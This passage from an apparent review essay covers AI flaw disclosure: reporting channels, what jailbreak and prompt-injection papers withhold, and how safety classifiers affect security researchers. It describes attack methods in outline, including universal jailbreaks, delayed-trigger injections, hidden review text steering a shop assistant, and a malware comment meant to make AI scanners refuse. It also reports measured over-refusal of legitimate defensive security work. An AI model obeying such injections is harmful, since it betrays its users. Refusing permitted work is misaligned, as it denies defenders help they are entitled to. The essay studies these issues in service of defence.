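Even a finder who signs nothing has to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only 3 let people report anonymously, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 passed reports to other organisations or coordinated with them. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Only 2 systems asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they need this information to prioritise them.

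*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that many of the AI researchers its team met didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and fewer still had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, and points out that filing the same flaw with a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

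The team built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting form, to remove this work. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and four from coordinating bodies. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The researchers wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, most of which appear only when relevant.

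The finder first answers three questions on FLARE-AI's form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form doesn't accept the material and directs her to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. Otherwise she describes the flaw and names the affected models. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients, such as the developers of those models, CERT/CC and incident databases, and produces a report in a standard format that their software can read. She can remove recipients, send the report, or download it without sending it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

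Two staff members of CERT/CC's parent organisation are co-authors of the paper, and the team designed the reports to fit CERT/CC's process for flaws that affect several vendors. On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they didn't name, and said they were still connecting the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate what the tool did at launch when they write that it routes submissions directly into CERT/CC's process.

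Coordinators also do more than deliver reports. FLARE-AI doesn't test whether a jailbreak works, grade it, negotiate an embargo or pay anyone. The independent clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would do all of this. It would also vet the people who submit reports, have specialists check dangerous outputs, alert the relevant governments at the same time as the companies, and publish how long each company took to respond.

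### One jailbreak, four vendors

Say that Maya discovers a universal jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Maya applies to OpenAI's bounty, is accepted and signs the agreement. OpenAI confirms that her prompt defeats all five questions, pays her $50,000 and trains its filters to block it. The jailbreak still works on the other three companies' models, but her finding is now confidential, so she has to ask OpenAI for permission or find a lawyer before she can warn them. She could have emailed Anthropic and xAI before signing, and that would have been wise. But OpenAI's April round paid the full reward only to the first person to succeed, which gives a finder a reason to hurry.

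OpenAI could warn the others itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list xAI as a member, and outsiders don't know how much the members use the agreement. Maya may never be able to say publicly that one prompt got through four companies' safeguards, which is probably the most important thing she learned.

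With a clearing house, Maya would submit the jailbreak once. Specialists would check the output and grade it, and all four companies would hear about it on the same day. They could share examples for training their filters, so the slower companies wouldn't have to start from nothing. When the embargo ended, she would collect a reward from a common fund and publish a general account under her own name.

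In the meantime, more people would have a working jailbreak, at four companies, the clearing house and several government offices, and any of them could leak it. Far fewer people would have it under a confidential bounty. The clearing house also couldn't force any company to act. If xAI still hadn't responded when the embargo ended, even a general account might help someone attack its model, but waiting would let the slowest company decide when the public hears about the other three. It would probably be best to publish on the agreed date, leave out the method, and say that xAI hasn't fixed the problem. Users and regulators could then put pressure on xAI, though attackers would also learn that its model was still vulnerable.

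Nobody runs such a clearing house yet. Maya could fill in FLARE-AI's form and get a well-organised report with a list of everyone who should receive it. She might then have to send most of the copies herself, and for Google she would again have to use the thumbs-down button.

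## What do authors withhold, and does withholding reduce misuse?

Researchers who have reported an attack, or found nobody willing to take the report, still have to decide what to publish. Papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection usually explain this choice in a short ethics statement. The statements from 2025 and 2026 describe opposite choices, sometimes made for the same reason.

### Release decisions in recent papers

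For *ADVERSA*, Harry Owiredu-Ashley had one AI model try to jailbreak three others in 15 conversations, and it succeeded in four. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, but did not notify any vendor before publication because the jailbreaks relied on framings that earlier papers had already described.

However, Owiredu-Ashley lists the attacking model among the released materials. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a model to write them. An attacker with enough computing power could use that model to produce new prompts, which would be more useful than a handful of old ones. Withholding the old prompts therefore prevents less misuse than it seems to.

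*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) withholds more of what an attacker would want. Its authors described their strategy and how they measured success, but shared their database of successful templates only with the affected vendors. They say further release should be restricted if publication turns out to do net harm. That would protect only what they had kept private, since a published paper can't be recalled.

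Other authors treat release as a question of timing. *GitInject* (2026) covers injections against AI agents that automatically check and ship code. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and released a testing tool with working attack examples after the agreed period ended. They say the vendors had a chance to respond, but they don't claim that the vendors had fixed everything.

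*Defusing Explosive Prompts* came out earlier, while vendors were still being notified. Its dataset, attack generator and all product-specific details are being withheld until every affected vendor has had a standard period to make repairs. Vetted researchers can then request the generator. But the paper already explains how to build an injection that waits for a trigger, and reports that such injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials on nine commercial agents, compared with at most 3% for ordinary injections. A competent reader could write such an injection from the explanation, so the embargo mostly keeps attackers from getting a ready-made supply.

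This delay also hurts defenders. When the team retrained existing detectors on the generator's output, the success rate of these attacks fell from 34.3% with no defence to about 8%. Companies that make detectors can't do the same until they get the generator or build their own. Sending it to them before other researchers get it would let them retrain sooner without giving it to the public.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* took the opposite approach and published its templates, leaving blanks where the harmful requests had been. The template is what gets a request past the safeguards, and every attacker already has a request to put in it. The team's tests filled the blanks from a public list of harmful requests. The team also encrypted the models' answers, which was more useful because the answers can stay dangerous after the vulnerability is fixed.

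The case for printing templates is stronger for *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies what happens inside a model when a role-play prompt gets past its training. Other researchers can't check its results without the exact prompts. The authors printed four of them, tested only open-weight models on their own machines, and recommended access controls for anything executable.

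### "Already known" as a reason

Authors often justify their disclosure decisions by saying that attackers could work out the technique anyway, but this reason can support almost any decision. Owiredu-Ashley used it to argue that vendors didn't need a warning. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* uses it to defend publishing the method, although its authors gave OpenAI the full details first.

*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) claims that its methods are public or trivially rediscoverable and that it introduces no new risk, but it omits details that would directly help someone misuse the work. If those details would help, publishing them would add risk, so the technique isn't quite as well known as the paper suggests. The authors may mean that the idea is common but a version that works well isn't. That position is reasonable, but it requires them to say which parts are common.

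*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) admits that people could misuse the examples it prints, and says its authors released the method to help others build defences. Its ethics statement doesn't mention reporting the method to a vendor, which would have been the most direct way to help.

The claim that withholding does little to reduce misuse is easiest to accept when authors can show where attackers already get the material. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reprints much of a jailbreak that its maker distributes on GitHub and Reddit. One forum that discusses the jailbreak gets 37,000 visitors a week. The paper omits the harmful examples and analyses how the prompt imitates an abusive relationship, which would be hard to do without quoting it. The paper may bring the jailbreak to a few new readers, but withholding the text would have kept it from very few attackers.

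### Conference rules

Conferences have some power over these choices because researchers need to publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a survey whose current version runs to mid-2026, compares the ethics rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't comply.

| Conference | Main requirements in 2026 |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | A titled ethics section that identifies who is affected, weighs benefits against harms, explains the decision to proceed, and lists mitigations or the harms that remain |
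| IEEE S&P | A titled ethics section, with most other items depending on the work |
| ACM CCS | USENIX's rules, if the work raises ethical issues |
| NDSS | An account of the possible harm from both doing and publishing the research |
| IEEE EuroS&P | A weighing of benefits and harms, in rules of a sentence or two |
| ACM AsiaCCS | A brief general requirement |

The first four conferences in the table also expect coordinated disclosure when authors find a vulnerability. According to Happe and Cito's comparison, only USENIX and CCS ask about misuse by others, and only in some cases. The table lists no requirement to withhold an attack. Conferences also want results to be reproducible, and the team that published templates with blank slots cites CCS's open science policy as a reason for releasing them.

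Machine learning conferences ask for less. On the 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors state whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and they may answer no if they explain why. ICML requires an impact statement but offers a stock sentence for authors who see nothing to discuss. Happe and Cito cite an earlier audit of NeurIPS impact statements to argue that a norm alone doesn't make authors deal with harm.

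### Secrecy and caution in papers on hacking agents

Happe and Cito then checked how 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 handled these questions. The papers describe AI agents that break into computer systems. Jailbreaking isn't their main subject, but nine teams bypassed a model's refusals to get their agent to work.

Half the papers released something an attacker could use. Of these, 21 published their code and six printed attack prompts without the full code. Happe and Cito count the other 27 as having withheld their material. Only four of those cited security reasons or offered limited access, and the other 23 didn't mention release. Their authors may have been cautious, or they may have had commercial plans or untidy code.

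| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Withheld them (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Took a concrete precaution | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Took a concrete precaution or gave general defensive advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

A concrete precaution means reporting a flaw, restricting access, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. In the right-hand column, the only concrete precaution Happe and Cito found was withholding itself, so the 23 silent papers took none. With only 27 papers in each group, the differences could be due to chance. They still don't support the idea that authors who keep their tools private have thought harder about misuse. Someone about to publish an attack tool may have more reason to discuss misuse.

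Of the 54 papers, 91% described measures to protect the researchers' own laboratories, such as isolating the agent from other machines, but only 15% reported a concrete precaution against misuse by others. None of the nine teams that bypassed a model's refusals reported the bypass to the model's vendor. They treated it as part of the experimental set-up, whereas a jailbreak paper would have treated it as a finding.

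Happe and Cito recorded only what authors wrote in their papers, so some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules. Happe and Cito doubt that those rules will change much, since authors can meet most of them by describing harms without preventing any.

### The MLCommons criteria applied to two findings

Maple and colleagues come closer to a test for deciding what to release. They ask how much harm a weakness could cause (severity), whether the attack works on other models (transferability), how easily someone could repeat it (scalability), whether anyone can fix it (patchability), and what it might lead to later. They treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. They set no weights or thresholds, so users of the criteria have to rely on their own judgement.

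Suppose Maya, the researcher from Boston, has found two attacks. The first uses hidden text in a customer review to make one online shop's assistant tell people that a rival brand of kettle is out of stock. The second is a short prompt that gets six open-weight models to give serious help with making a pathogen.

| Criterion | Kettle injection | Pathogen jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost sales and annoyed customers | Possibly many deaths |
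| Transferability | Depends on how this shop feeds reviews to its assistant | Works on six models and perhaps more |
| Scalability | One review reaches every shopper who asks about kettles | Anyone can paste the prompt |
| Patchability | The shop can repair its assistant within days | Nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded |
| Later consequences | Other shops test their own assistants | Attackers adapt the prompt to hosted models |

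Maya can publish everything about the kettles, including the hidden text, once the shop has made its repair. The high scalability is a reason to wait until then, but not to keep the details secret permanently. She should not publish the pathogen prompt or the models' answers, but she should give them to the developers and to a government body that tests models. She can still tell the public that safeguards on open-weight models failed.

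MLCommons was stricter than this with its own results on weapons. It published only figures pooled across all eight models and expects never to publish anything more detailed on weapons. One consideration was whether attackers mainly lack materials or information, since information helps them more if they lack it. Despite the severity of child sexual exploitation, MLCommons plans to publish separate results for each model in that category once it can give margins of error. Child-safety experts told it that such results would help organisations that respond to this exploitation.

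MLCommons also has a reason for secrecy unrelated to misuse. A developer who trains a model on the test prompts can raise the model's score without making it safer. This concern applies to benchmarks, so it gives Maya no reason to hide the text about kettles.

The kettle and pathogen cases are easy because most of the criteria support the same decision. Patchability is harder to apply when the criteria conflict. If nobody can fix a flaw, publishing the attack does lasting damage, but users also need to know about the danger for as long as it exists. Maya can often resolve this by describing the danger without the attack, though that is harder with prompt injection.

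The list also omits whether attackers already have the technique, a factor in Anthropic's draft severity scale. If the pathogen prompt were already circulating on a busy forum, withholding it from a paper would prevent much less misuse.

### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, begin by asking whether withholding research reduces misuse. OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and critics had objected, using arguments from software security, that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy didn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often held for software, but that nobody had shown they held for AI.

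In their account, publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have found it otherwise. It helps defenders if it tells them something new and draws more people into working on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can reach everyone cheaply. Ordinary software flaws tend to meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and other people could well have found the same flaw.

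Their best counterexample is a 2003 paper by a computer security researcher, which showed how to work out a building's master key from a key to one of its rooms. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the customs of computer security, where repairs are easy.

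Prompt injection and jailbreaks fall between software and locks, and the answer changes with what a researcher has found:

| Condition | Flaw in one hosted assistant | Technique that works on many models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since many people look for the same kinds of leak | Probably, if it is simple; less so if it took hundreds of attempts |
| Can they use it once it is public? | Yes, until the vendor closes the route | Yes, often by copying a few sentences |
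| Do defenders learn something new? | Yes | Yes, unless the paper only repeats that models obey text they read |
| Is there an effective solution? | A partial one, such as blocking outside images | Filters and restrictions, which some attackers get around |
| Can the solution reach everyone? | Yes, through the vendor's servers | Not people running downloaded models |

Publishing the details of a flaw in one hosted assistant probably favours defenders once the vendor has blocked the attack, because the flaw then meets most of the conditions. A technique that works on many models meets fewer of them, which weakens Bargury's case for sharing newly invented injections openly.

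Shevlane and Dafoe were more pessimistic about AI than this, but they were mainly concerned with AI that imitates people, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That trick works because people trust a familiar voice, which no company can change with an update. Microsoft, by contrast, could change Copilot for all its users at once.

They also reject an excuse that appears in several ethics statements, that other researchers have published similar work or soon will. They argue that authors should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do, because if everyone reasons that one more paper adds nothing, the field ends up publishing everything. This is a good objection to rushing out a new technique because a rival group is close behind. It is less persuasive about a technique that has been public for years, since authors can't make it secret again.

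### Evidence on the effects of publication

Studies of ordinary software found that public disclosure of flaws was followed by both faster patches and more attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that once a flaw became public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) examined 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret and found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000 after the flaws became public.

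Neither historical result transfers directly to language models. Public pressure may still make an AI vendor act faster, but the vendor often can't fully patch the flaw. The flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş studied were also unusual, because attackers had found every one of them before the public did. Their figures therefore can't show what happens when a researcher publishes something that no attacker knew about.

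There is some evidence that people reuse public attack phrases against AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite, and results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of the 15,387 confirmed injections, 95% used one of 54 templates, and one template appeared on 1,018 hosts, which suggests copying or shared software.

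But their method exaggerates the amount of reuse. They searched for 3,963 phrases that they had compiled from research papers, blog posts and public demonstrations and then varied, so they would have missed any injection in original wording. The result shows that well-known phrases are common on the web, but not what share of all injections they make up or whether anyone took them from a paper.

Many people who used these phrases were also not attackers in the usual sense. More than 4,000 injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract secrets. When the team tested injections on 13 models, the models followed them at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the input included the web page's structure. Copying a famous phrase is easy, but current evidence suggests that it rarely works.

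A detailed paper can give an attacker much more than a phrase. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into runnable tests, in 28 minutes on average. On average, success rates were within 0.26 percentage points of the published ones, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. For eight attacks, the agents had only the paper's text, and success rates averaged about four points below the published ones.

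Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original authors' code, and the average success rate was 86.3% with it and 66.5% without. The code added about five percentage points for two of the attacks and nearly 49 for the most complicated one. Withholding code can therefore weaken copies of an elaborate attack, but it barely affects an attack that consists mainly of a clever prompt.

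This is the strongest evidence that a published description can be enough. It doesn't show that withholding is useless, because many jailbreak papers print the wording of their prompts. An account that names only the category of an attack, as *ADVERSA* does, gives an AI agent much less to use. The attacked models were also old. Average success was 79% on GPT-3.5-Turbo but 30% on GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, so published attacks may lose much of their value as vendors replace their models, though downloaded models don't improve in this way. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help attackers, and have published its code.

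Their result also changes who gains from a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a technique but couldn't have discovered it. AI agents now supply some of the skill, so less capable attackers can use papers they couldn't have used in 2020. But Google DeepMind's teams of agents found working injections by themselves, so an attacker with similar resources needs published papers less. Withholding is probably most effective against attackers who have the resources to run an AI agent for half an hour but not to search at length for new attacks.

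None of this measures whether withholding reduces misuse. That would require comparing how often attackers used published techniques with how often they used similar withheld ones. A simple count would mislead, because authors tend to withhold the techniques they consider most dangerous, and attackers who rediscover a withheld technique don't announce it. No study of jailbreaks or prompt injection seems to have overcome these problems.

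AI vendors are in the best position to find out whether withholding reduces misuse. They could search their records for a technique before and after its publication and report whether its use rose, by how much and for how long. Coordinators could also randomize embargo lengths for minor flaws and compare the outcomes. Until someone does this, claims in ethics statements that withholding prevented harm, or that publication caused none, are guesses.

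## How do automated filters affect people who study and describe attacks?

A researcher who has decided what to publish may still have trouble producing it. Many people now use AI models to analyse malware, test code, and edit or translate drafts. The companies that run those models use filters to keep criminals from getting the same help, and the filters sometimes block researchers too.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

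A classifier of this kind is a smaller AI system that checks what users send to the main model, what the model writes back, or both. Its developers train it on examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges. It then scores each new request by how closely it resembles the forbidden ones, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developers set.

Fable 5 launched with a two-stage check for hacking. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier then makes the final decision about anything the first stage flags.

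A filter with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the change to frustrate people, but wanted to make the model widely available for other kinds of work.

Some security work falls outside the margin because Anthropic means to block it. The company sorts requests into four categories:

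| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, hiding from antivirus software, removing stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks), bug bounty work, writing exploits | Block everything until it can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction out of caution |
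| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart, teaching | Allow everything, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

When Fable 5 turns away a bug bounty hunter, it is applying a policy, but when it blocks a teacher's lesson, it is making a mistake. A more accurate classifier would help the teacher, but Anthropic would have to know who was asking to let the bug bounty hunter through.

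Anthropic's four lists don't name prompt injection or jailbreaks. The company only says that getting Claude to reveal its hidden instructions is outside the classifiers' scope. Someone who wants Fable 5's help with an injection test has to guess whether the test counts as red teaming, which Anthropic blocks, or education, which it allows.

The strict safeguards seem to stop most attacks. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple. But the UK government's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting flaws.

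In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to get Fable 5 back online after the US government's export controls. The classifier blocks the jailbreak behind the dispute in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though the company thought the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work.

### Why most flags can be wrong

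Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a company receives a million security-related requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,970 | 979,030 | 1,000,000 |

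The filter handles 98% of all requests correctly, but fewer than 5% of its flags (990 of 20,970) are right. Harmless requests are so much more common than malicious ones that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the malicious requests the filter catches, even though it catches nearly all of them.

Suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the filter catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. It now flags 900 malicious requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 31% of flagged requests are malicious. But 100 malicious requests get through instead of 10. The original, stricter setting stops 90 more malicious requests and blocks about 200 extra harmless ones for each. Blocking that many isn't justified if the malicious users want help with rude emails, but it may be justified if they want to shut down a hospital.

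Wrongful blocks also affect some users far more than others, which an average error rate doesn't show. At a 2% error rate, someone who asks one security question a month will rarely be wrongly blocked, while someone who asks 50 a day has about a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block on any given day, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person who works on exploits keeps using the same suspicious words.

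### Measured refusals

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares filters on three unnamed commercial AI platforms. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems. The researchers used the same language model on each platform, set every filter to its strictest level, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research.

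| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Among the filters that check users' prompts, Platform 3's caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. A company with a filter like Platform 3's could therefore block far fewer harmless prompts, without letting many more attacks through, by building a better classifier instead of moving the threshold.

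Unit 42 finished its tests before 10 March 2025, and the filters have probably changed since. The harmless prompts came from collections about photography, general knowledge, mathematics and ordinary Python code, with a few sensitive words added, so security researchers' prompts would probably have been blocked more often. All six prompts that Platform 2 wrongly blocked were requests to review code.

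For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI collected 2,390 prompts from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. Every request was legitimate. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question or gave only vague advice.

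The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to strengthen a system's defences (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs.

Campbell and colleagues found that students' prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. They describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the prompts by keyword, and a student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from one who doesn't. Vocabulary may therefore explain less of the gap than they suggest. Their further analysis supports this, because a program that compared the meaning of whole prompts predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack words and claims of permission.

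Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were on the defending team or in an authorised exercise, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers removed these statements, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them. This suspicion is reasonable, since anyone can claim to be authorised, but it leaves an honest defender with no way to show in the prompt that her request is legitimate.

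The study used models from 2024 and measured their answers instead of testing a separate classifier like Fable 5's, so its percentages don't measure how often Fable 5 refuses defenders. The blog post *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) overstates the result by describing the 12.2% as outright refusals, although the study's figure includes vague answers.

One small outside test of Fable 5 itself, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed author, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. The filters blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 15 on computer security. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for computer security could still be as high as 18%. The questions also tested general knowledge and didn't ask the model to work on an attack.

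A company can considerably improve a filter after launch. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had rewritten the rules defining forbidden biology content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The system then diverted about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model because of biology. The update didn't cover cybersecurity.

### Reports from security researchers

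Security researchers have described their own problems with the filters. These anecdotes can't show how often the filters block requests, because people rarely post about requests that went through.

In April 2026, Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got the same error each time. PiunikaWeb reports that one suspicious passage earlier in a conversation could block even a simple follow-up message, so researchers had to start again. A developer known as Theo said Claude Code stopped with an error when he asked it to analyse its own source code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the work to block on Fable 5, so Becker's complaint is mostly about the policy, while the error Theo described looks more like a false positive.

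In June, just after Fable 5's launch, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely related to hacking, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so this was an error by its own standard. The next month, Krell, a practitioner, told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attack code.

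### Filters and quoted attack text

People who write about attacks often have to quote them. Suppose Maya prepares a lesson on indirect prompt injection that includes the hidden line from the tomato page, and asks an AI tool to translate it into Portuguese. A misuse classifier might misclassify the lesson as a request to help with an attack. A filter that looks for injections in outside text might also flag it, in a sense correctly, because the lesson does contain an instruction aimed at an AI model. The tool would have to recognise that she is only quoting the instruction, and it couldn't rely on quotation marks, since an attacker could add them too.

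In the best-documented case, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

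Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused much of this work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic's published list classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so these refusals were apparently false positives. No student in the Scale AI study met a refusal when asking for help with logs. The team noted that these requests used little attack vocabulary, so the quoted commands, not the task itself, probably triggered the refusals Hugging Face met.

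Attackers have started trying to provoke such refusals. *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026 on the security company ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers added a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment did nothing when the script ran, but an AI scanner that read it might refuse to continue and never examine the malicious code below. ESET describes this as an attempt, so it isn't evidence that the trick worked. Companies can defend against it by having a person review any file that their scanners refuse to process.

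Nobody seems to have documented a filter blocking a paper, bug report or lesson about prompt injection while someone was editing, translating or reviewing it. Palmiotti's blog post is the closest case, but SC Media doesn't say what the post contained. The risk follows from how the filters work, and the Hugging Face case makes it more credible. We don't know how common the problem is, and a writer whose tool won't translate a page may switch tools without reporting it.

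### Notices, appeals and altered examples

A researcher who sees a notice at least knows that a filter has acted. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model. But at launch the company hid a different safeguard, which limited help with building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints Anthropic apologised and made that safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

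Notices matter especially to people who test models. If Maya wants to measure how often Fable 5 obeys injected text, and the system sends some of her tests to Opus, her results will mix the behavior of two models. Filters have already complicated ordinary benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers. It concludes that outsiders could no longer measure the model's abilities directly.

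Appeals are less developed. In a September 2026 letter, Anthropic (2026) told members of its programme for security professionals that they could report a suspected false positive through a form, and that its team would review the block. This helps people Anthropic has already approved. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models assign each user an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole company. It currently applies these blocks to suspicious biology and chemistry requests, and says it can't unblock an identifier. A jailbreak researcher who tests a model with questions about pathogens through a company's product could therefore permanently lose access through that product.

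Authors can also make their examples less likely to trigger a filter. Security writers often "defang" a dangerous web address by altering it so that nobody can click on it by accident. Maya could similarly replace the operative part of an injection with a description in brackets. This would make her lesson safer for an AI assistant to read, but a filter might still block it. The Scale AI result suggests that models respond more to a prompt's meaning than to its wording, so a clear description of an attack could also cause a refusal.

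Encoding the example could make matters worse, because a filter may treat encoded text as a warning sign. Attackers also use codes and encryption to get instructions past filters, as Adversa did in its test of Grok. Maya's safest choice is probably to keep the attack examples in a separate file and give the translation tool only the text around them. She would then have to translate or check the examples herself. No published test seems to have compared these methods.

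### Access for verified defenders

Companies can also loosen the filters for people they have identified. This deals with the problem that Campbell and colleagues found, because a company can attach permission to an account, and an attacker can't gain that permission just by typing a claim into a prompt. Keeping the filter at full strength for verified users would also achieve very little if they rarely sent malicious requests. If only one in 100,000 of their requests were malicious, only roughly one in 2,000 flags from the invented filter described earlier would be correct.

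Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access to versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser cybersecurity filters. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, and Specialized Access covers tests on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

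OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. SecurityBrief US reports that the company later expanded it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave members at the highest levels a model with fewer restrictions on security work. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals verify their identity, while companies request access for a team. OpenAI's Japanese application page, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, says the company doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

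Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who hit a block in the morning and had access within three hours. The newsletter also reports an impression that Anthropic favoured people with public work and a connection to a specific organisation. These are useful signs of good faith, but beginners don't have them.

Anthropic's rules leave several groups with little or nothing:

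| Applicant | What the programme offers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A student with a free account | Nothing | She needs a paid plan, a photo ID and security work to describe |
| An independent researcher who writes exploits | Defense Access | Only organisations can get access for exploit development |
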